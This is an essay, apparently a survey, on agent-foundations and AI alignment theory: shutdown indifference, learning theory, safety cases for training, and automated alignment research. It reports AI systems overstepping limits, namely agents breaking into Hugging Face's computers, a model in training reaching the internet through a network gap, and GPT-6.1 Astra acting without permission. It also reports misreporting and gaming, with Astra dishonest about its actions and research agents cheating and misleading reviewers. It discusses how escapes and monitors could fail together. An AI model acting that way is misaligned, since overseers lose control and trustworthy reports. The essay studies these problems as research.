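In 2015, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong studied an agent with a shutdown button. They adjusted its scoring so that the agent expected to do equally well whether or not anyone pressed the button. The agent then had no reason to stop people from pressing it, but also no reason to keep the button working or to give its successor one.

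Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2016. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows the plan's true value and will stop a bad one, waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the robot's uncertainty about what she wants gives it a reason to let her switch it off. But if she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better to ignore her if she is wrong more than 40% of the time. The robot also has no reason to wait if it becomes certain that its plan is good.

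An agent could try to learn its owner's goals by watching her. In 2018 Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that inferring goals from behaviour requires assumptions about how people make mistakes. A woman who always loses at chess may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose, and her moves fit both explanations equally well. Preferring the simpler explanation does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the best one.

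| Topic | Proved | Still open | Known use in a deployed AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic world models | With a reflective oracle, agents can reason about environments that contain agents like themselves. Some concepts must carry over between models that make the same predictions. | A practical theory of an agent inside its world, and a way to find a goal's objects in an unfamiliar model | None |
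| Decision theory | Programs that read each other's code can cooperate by proof. Some updateless agents have no reason to modify themselves. | What an agent should assume would happen if it chose differently, and how to coordinate its separate choices | None |
| Logical uncertainty | A computable method can assign probabilities to mathematical claims that no permitted trader can exploit. | A fast method with useful guarantees on a particular day | None |
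| Vingean reflection | Chains of proof-based agents can approve their successors under special assumptions. | A way for an agent that weighs probabilities to approve a different, smarter successor | None, although there is code for a proof assistant |
| Error tolerance | An agent can be indifferent to a shutdown button, or have a reason to defer to a well-informed person. | An agent that preserves its own correctability and passes it on | None |
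| Value specification | Behaviour alone does not reveal a person's goals, even with a preference for simple explanations. | Which assumptions about human error are correct, and how to state a goal safely | None |

The table supports Dewey's doubts about applications more than the reviewers' doubts about quality. Researchers have proved something substantial on every topic, and logical induction gave a precise answer to a question that had been vague. But many of the results show limits or prove that something exists, and an engineer can't build a system from these alone. They could still help people avoid mistakes, though that benefit is hard to see in a list of deployed systems.

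### MIRI's changes of course

MIRI has changed its priorities several times. In 2016 it began a second agenda, on machine learning. MIRI (2017) announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing its 2014 programme, by then called agent foundations. MIRI later described the new directions as "engineering-heavy" and dated them from 2017 to 2020.

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default, so outsiders could not judge that work as Open Philanthropy had judged the earlier papers. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the new research directions, and its research leaders began looking for more promising ones.

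In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI announced that its top priorities were now public communication and policy, although it would continue to support some technical research. It had become more pessimistic about people solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) called this parting ways, while Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. One reader of MIRI's announcement found this surprising, reasoning that a pause is beneficial because it gives people extra time for work such as the research MIRI had just stopped supporting.

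MIRI attributed its change of course to a lack of time, so the decision isn't an admission that results about idealised reasoners are irrelevant. It does count against the hope that a small team could finish the theory before it was needed. Other groups have taken up the work, and LessWrong's index lists conferences on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026.

### Mathematics, science or neither

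Researchers still disagree about what kind of work this is. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argued that it is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Mathematicians can study any axioms they like, but he wants to understand agents in the real world. He can't run experiments on the powerful agents he cares about, as a scientist would, because they don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build as a test. He thinks people already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it. His model is the theory of computation, which needed no experiments once people had found the right definition.

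The longest reply came from an anonymous critic who does not work on AI safety. The critic argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Computation may also have been unusually easy to formalise. Altair could test his ideas on people and current AI models, which are both at least partly agents. The critic saw little reason to trust a theory about the first powerful AI systems if it offers no insight into people or current models.

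Another commenter answered that thought experiments and mathematics had produced many of science's basic concepts, from Galileo's relativity to information theory, and that most experiments also lead nowhere. The critic replied that those concepts succeeded because scientists later tested them. Other readers pointed out a flaw in Altair's choice of Turing as a model. Altair had written that Turing wanted to help people build better computers, but Turing was trying to solve a problem in logic.

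Mateusz Bagiński, who was more sympathetic, thought the theory of agents might turn out to resemble biology. Biologists found by measurement that an animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power of 3/4, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy uses about 1,000 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived this from the branching networks that carry supplies through the body. They might never have looked for the derivation without those measurements.

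One commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, which is extremely difficult to test. Altair replied that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and that he worries constantly about whether his assumptions fit reality. But after more than three years of work, he did not yet have a theory to test, and he would not be surprised if developing one took a few more years.

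Guided by the theory of Solomonoff induction, Wyeth predicted that language models would be reasonably good at continuing sequences produced by random programs, without extra training for the task. An experiment suggested that they are. He also pointed to Peter Bloem's finding that training a model on similar sequences first makes it better at predicting ordinary text. Wyeth called the connection very loose, but he had used an idealised theory to predict how a real system would behave, which is the kind of evidence Dewey had asked for in 2017. These results are about prediction, though, and give little evidence of what such a system would do with a goal.

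Ngo said in the same discussion that he had changed his mind dramatically and now held something close to the view he had criticised in 2018. He now thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. The argument continued in June 2026 under the post *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* (2026). Its author wrote that the comparison was not meant as a critique. He or she added that using regulation to prevent the development of superintelligence should come far ahead of both theoretical and practical safety research, at least until there are strong guarantees that superintelligence would be safe.

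## Can theory still come first when capable AI systems are already in use?

Building a theory "in advance" can now mean building it before any general reasoner exists, before AI systems outperform people at most intellectual work, or before a company trains or releases a particular system. In 2013 MIRI's researchers did not have to specify which they meant, because nobody had built a general reasoner.

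### The deadlines that remain

Whether general reasoners already exist depends on how general a system has to be. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that read research papers, devised ways to train other models, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Two months later, OpenAI published proofs by an unreleased model in number theory, geometry, algebra and mathematical physics. These systems seem to learn, infer and plan across many domains, so by a broad definition the theory can no longer come before the first general reasoner. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, the performance of a median person on most cognitive tasks, and judged that current models did not yet meet it.

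Measures of capability don't settle the disagreement. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recounts how OpenAI's researchers gave an AI system elementary arithmetic problems five years ago. The researchers were elated when it scored 55%, against 60% for children aged 9 to 12. This shows how fast AI has improved at mathematics, but not how well it does in other fields. The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader because it combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Chen and his co-authors used it to compare Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 156, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 158. Such an index can rank two systems, but no score on it marks where a system becomes general.

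Nobody has shown that AI systems outperform people at most intellectual work, so a theory could still arrive before systems that do. In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". That is a company's account of its own industry, and it doesn't show how much time is left. The faults of recent models don't show this either. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in tests, the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, but a system can have both faults and still be extremely capable.

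Each new model sets a new deadline for theorists, but there is little time between models. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi pointed out that GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier. Theorists who need years to prove something can't start again for each version. Their results have to cover a whole method of training, so that engineers can apply them to a model that does not exist yet.

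Theorists can also now experiment on capable AI systems, as Karnofsky wanted. Soares thought the systems of his time were too far from general intelligence for such experiments to be much use. That objection is much weaker now, and several research programmes start from trained networks instead of idealised reasoners.

### The learning coefficient

Many different settings of a neural network's weights can produce the same behaviour. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how much room there is around a good setting. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose average error is within ε of the lowest. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to

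ε^λ,

apart from a factor that changes much more slowly. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. A small λ means that a large share of the nearby settings work almost as well as the best one.

Suppose two models each have a single weight w, receive inputs of 1 or −1, and should always output 0. The first multiplies the input by w, so its squared error is w². The second multiplies by w twice, as a network might in two successive layers, so its squared error is w⁴. To keep the error below 0.0001, w must be within 0.01 of zero in the first model, but only within 0.1 in the second. Making the error limit 10,000 times smaller shrinks these ranges by factors of 100 and 10. Since 100 is 10,000^(1/2) and 10 is 10,000^(1/4), the learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4. Counting weights would not reveal this difference, because both models have one.

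Watanabe proved that the coefficient matters for a learner that follows the rules of probability. After n examples, such a learner favours the region of settings with the lowest value of approximately

n·L + λ·ln n,

where L is the average error per example, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Imagine a crude solution whose error is higher by 0.01 per example but whose coefficient is lower by 10. After 1,000 examples, the extra error costs 10 and the lower coefficient saves about 69, so the learner prefers the crude solution. After 100,000 examples, the cost is 1,000 and the saving only 115. The preference switches at about 9,100 examples. The theory therefore predicts that a learner may change abruptly from one kind of solution to another as its data grows, even though nothing about the data has changed.

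Engineers train neural networks by adjusting the weights a little at a time, unlike Watanabe's learner, and no theorem guarantees that ordinary training passes through the same solutions at the same moments. Researchers can still estimate the coefficient near a network's current weights by randomly varying those weights and measuring how quickly the error rises. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used such estimates to divide the training of a small language model into stages. The stages matched changes in what the model had learned, beginning with which words tend to follow which and later including how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. This description was useful, but the researchers made it by looking back over the training run and did not forecast the stages.

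The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems behave as intended. The project's agenda for learning theory, *Learning Theory*, includes the question of whether these coefficients can predict when a model's capabilities or honesty will change. Such predictions would let engineers intervene before a model becomes deceptive. But the coefficient measures how much room a solution has, and two solutions with the same error and coefficient could still behave very differently in a situation that the training data left out.

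### Kosoy's guarantees for learners

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda stays closer to MIRI's original aims. Shallow Review's *Theory* describes the agenda's goal as a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and the AI systems people want, and defines what it means for the two to be aligned. The theory would then have to produce formal requirements for training.

Kosoy uses regret, a standard measure in learning theory. An agent's regret is the difference between the reward it collects and the reward it would have collected by following the best policy from the start. If a new taxi driver loses an hour to wrong turns in her first month and almost nothing afterwards, her regret nearly stops growing. Theorists can prove similar limits on regret for many learners, but they usually assume that the learner can recover from every mistake.

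A door with a four-digit code shows why it matters whether mistakes are reversible. If a wrong guess locks the door permanently, an agent that has to guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting in and learns nothing useful from failing. Its regret keeps growing as long as what it wanted is behind the door. In 2019 Kosoy proved a bound on regret without assuming that mistakes are reversible, by letting the agent occasionally hand a decision to an adviser who avoids such traps. This is a rare example of a guarantee that depends on an agent asking for help at the right time. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and the agent has to start with a finite list of hypotheses about its environment.

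The true environment might not be among the agent's hypotheses. AIXI has this problem whenever its world contains another AIXI. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed an approach in which a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent then prepares for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. If it knows that a bridge takes 20 minutes and a ferry takes between 10 and 40, it uses the bridge, without having to assign a probability to each possible ferry time. AISI wants a theorem showing that regret grows more slowly than time even if the environment both contains traps and lies outside the agent's hypotheses.

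Some of Kosoy's newer results concern prediction. In ambiguous online learning, which she introduced in 2025, a learner may give several answers at once, but it makes a mistake if it leaves out the right answer or includes one that the true rule forbids. She proved that every class of rules falls into one of three groups, according to how many mistakes the best possible learner makes in N rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that number is fixed however large N is, or about √N, or about N. Over a million rounds, that could mean ten mistakes, a thousand or a million. AISI asks whether anyone can extend the framework to deep networks to predict how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

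These theorems are precise, but nobody can yet apply them to a frontier model. In its agenda, AISI asks for guarantees about agents that can run on real hardware, instead of "theoretical proxies such as Solomonoff inductors". In particular, it wants a hypothesis language that favours simple hypotheses, as Solomonoff's rule does, and still lets an agent plan in a reasonable amount of time.

### The questions AISI wants answered

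AISI's agenda consists of questions rather than results. Many of them arise because a training set never fully determines what a model learns. Infinitely many functions can match the same data but differ on all other inputs, and which one the model learns depends on the optimiser, the architecture and other choices. AISI complains that most explanations of failures in new situations are after-the-fact stories, and it wants quantitative theories that could have predicted the failures.

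One group of questions concerns the diamond machine's problem. People care about suffering, biodiversity and other things that no AI system observes directly. AISI asks when an agent could work out a hidden goal from its observations and occasional human judgements, and how many judgements it would need. If the agent can't recover the exact goal, it might still find upper and lower limits on the value of each action. For example, it might learn that rerouting a river is worth between −1,000 and 50, and leaving it alone between −1 and 1. It could then reject rerouting without learning its exact value. Nobody has shown that an agent could learn limits narrow enough to rule out catastrophes and still leave it something useful to do.

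Another group concerns the guarantees that theorists already have. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed a method in which one AI system defends a claim by breaking it into steps and another estimates how likely each step is. AISI notes that results about methods like this guarantee some property, such as honesty, in all but a fraction ε of cases. If ε is 1 in 100,000 and a system takes 10 million actions a day, it may fail 100 times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system can do in those cases. AISI asks how to limit the damage from these errors, and how to keep the error rate from rising when people use the system in new ways. Some of the proofs also assume that training has reached an equilibrium, where neither AI system could do better by changing only its own strategy, and engineers would need a way to check this.

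### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries, where the argument has to be ready before the system goes into use. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed applying safety cases even earlier, to the training of a model.

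Its post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, followed several incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training used a gap in the network's configuration to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

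The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. To avoid rewarding a model for cheating, engineers should check the training tasks and penalise attempts to exploit them. They should contain the model in isolated environments and keep attacking those environments to find the gaps. They should monitor its actions, with alerts that can pause a run automatically. OpenAI also wants managers to record dissenting opinions before a run and senior leaders to approve it.

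OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Thezvi thought the list was good but doubted that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence, and he worried about relying on a list of known risks. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it.

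By 18 November 2026, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had made safety cases part of its process and was training frontier models without live internet access. It said that during research it could not yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it relied heavily on containment. These are sensible engineering measures, but they do not provide most of what a theory would have to supply.

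Engineers can test each safeguard separately and still not know how often they fail together. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of trying to escape during a run, the containment has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the monitors have a 1 in 100 chance of missing the escape. If these events are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is one in a million. But a model that is clever enough to get out may also be good at hiding. If the monitors miss half of all successful escapes, the chance is 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times as high. To know the real rate, engineers would need either many observed failures, which everyone wants to avoid, or a theory of how the failures are connected. The Alignment Research Center's estimates for random networks were a first attempt at calculating the probability of rare events without waiting for them to happen, but those networks were untrained.

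A safety case for a training run also has to be made before the run starts. Engineers can't yet examine the finished model, so they have to argue from the training method and from earlier models. AISI wants a theory that could predict which learning schedule would push a model towards harmful behaviour. At present, engineers can only train the model in a container and watch for signs of trouble. A theorem about a class of training runs would let them rule out some runs before starting them, which is close to what MIRI meant by working in advance.

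### The 722 manuscripts

If AI systems could write this theory themselves, the short time between models might matter less. Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems in 2014 partly because they thought people could not safely leave such problems to machines. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which tests part of that claim.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the resulting manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions include work on a new region in which the Riemann zeta function is never zero. The Riemann hypothesis, a stronger claim about where that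 function's zeros lie, remains unproved.

About 42% of the main results in the collection have a proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Readers can rely on those proofs without trusting the model, because Lean checks every step. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen others. thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. This is what one would expect if formal checking works, although three cases in two days are a small sample.

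OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released earlier, in August, had better coverage, with a Lean proof for every result. OpenAI estimated that finding the ten solutions with its model would have cost about $2,000 at its public prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model's help.

A correct proof can still be less original than it appears. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems when it had only found existing solutions. Outsiders also can't yet repeat the October experiment. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advises people to treat claims about solving problems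 with a single agent as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model. His caution concerns how the model found the results, and anyone can still check a result that has a Lean proof.

As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the open problem. For instance, you might formalise the twin prime conjecture as the statement that beyond every number there is a p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. If you typed "or" instead of "and", the statement would follow from the ancient proof that there are infinitely many primes, and Lean would accept the proof even though it established nothing new.

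### Automated alignment researchers

Chen and his co-authors tested whether AI systems could do a different kind of research, finding ways to train bad behaviors out of a model. They chose ten behaviors, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs and following harmful instructions hidden in a document. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings and tried again.

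The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that improved from 60% to 80% would score 0.5, because it had closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. A method that scored 0.5 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third had a total of 0, so an agent could not succeed by fixing only the easiest case. Methods also failed if they clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Agents were not allowed to use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

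On all ten problems, the leading method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for the same benchmarks. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on each, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably owed something to luck. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a person.

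In the experiment closest to MIRI's concerns, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% in an automated audit of all ten problems. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A weaker system therefore improved a stronger one without having to predict its behavior. But it relied on a test that people had chosen beforehand, which can't detect a fault that nobody thought to test for.

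Chen and colleagues reviewed records of 1,601 methods and confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Most cases were harmless, since the agent only resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the winning methods involved cheating. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that they had not tested whether the improvements would persist through long training on other tasks.

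### Proving a theorem and choosing a definition

The mathematical manuscripts and Chen and colleagues' results are evidence that AI systems can, respectively, prove theorems people have already stated and improve a score people have already defined. Mint attributes much of the progress in mathematics to answers being right or wrong, which lets a model learn from its mistakes. The Alignment Project's questions mostly lack this advantage. If someone asks for "a formal definition of a deceptive goal", no program can check the answer.

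Logical induction shows how much can depend on the definition. A modern AI system might find a proof like Sawin and Demski's in an afternoon, but researchers would still have to decide which of the conflicting requirements to give up. Nobody could have asked a theorem prover to show that a logical inductor exists until Garrabrant and colleagues had written down their weaker criterion.

Chen and colleagues accept a similar limit. They contrast their benchmarks with tasks that people find hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. They also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a new fault into a test for it. This would automate part of defining the fault, but someone would still have to recognise the examples as faults.

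Soares and Fallenstein worried partly that an AI might deceive the people who relied on its research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a danger that does not require deception. Many tasks in alignment research have no clear standard of success, so honest AI systems could make the same systematic errors in all of them, and people and other AI systems might not notice. The researchers would then be confident that the next system was safe when it was not. Failing to find a solution would be less dangerous, because the researchers would know they had failed.

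The 2014 claim is therefore too broad as a claim about proofs. People can safely accept a proof from a machine they do not trust if they agree on the statement being proved and a reliable program checks the proof. This could greatly speed up work on the theory, including the search for definitions, because an AI system could quickly derive the consequences of each proposed definition. For example, it could prove that an agent indifferent to its shutdown button has no reason to keep the button working. A person would still have to recognize that this makes indifference an inadequate requirement.
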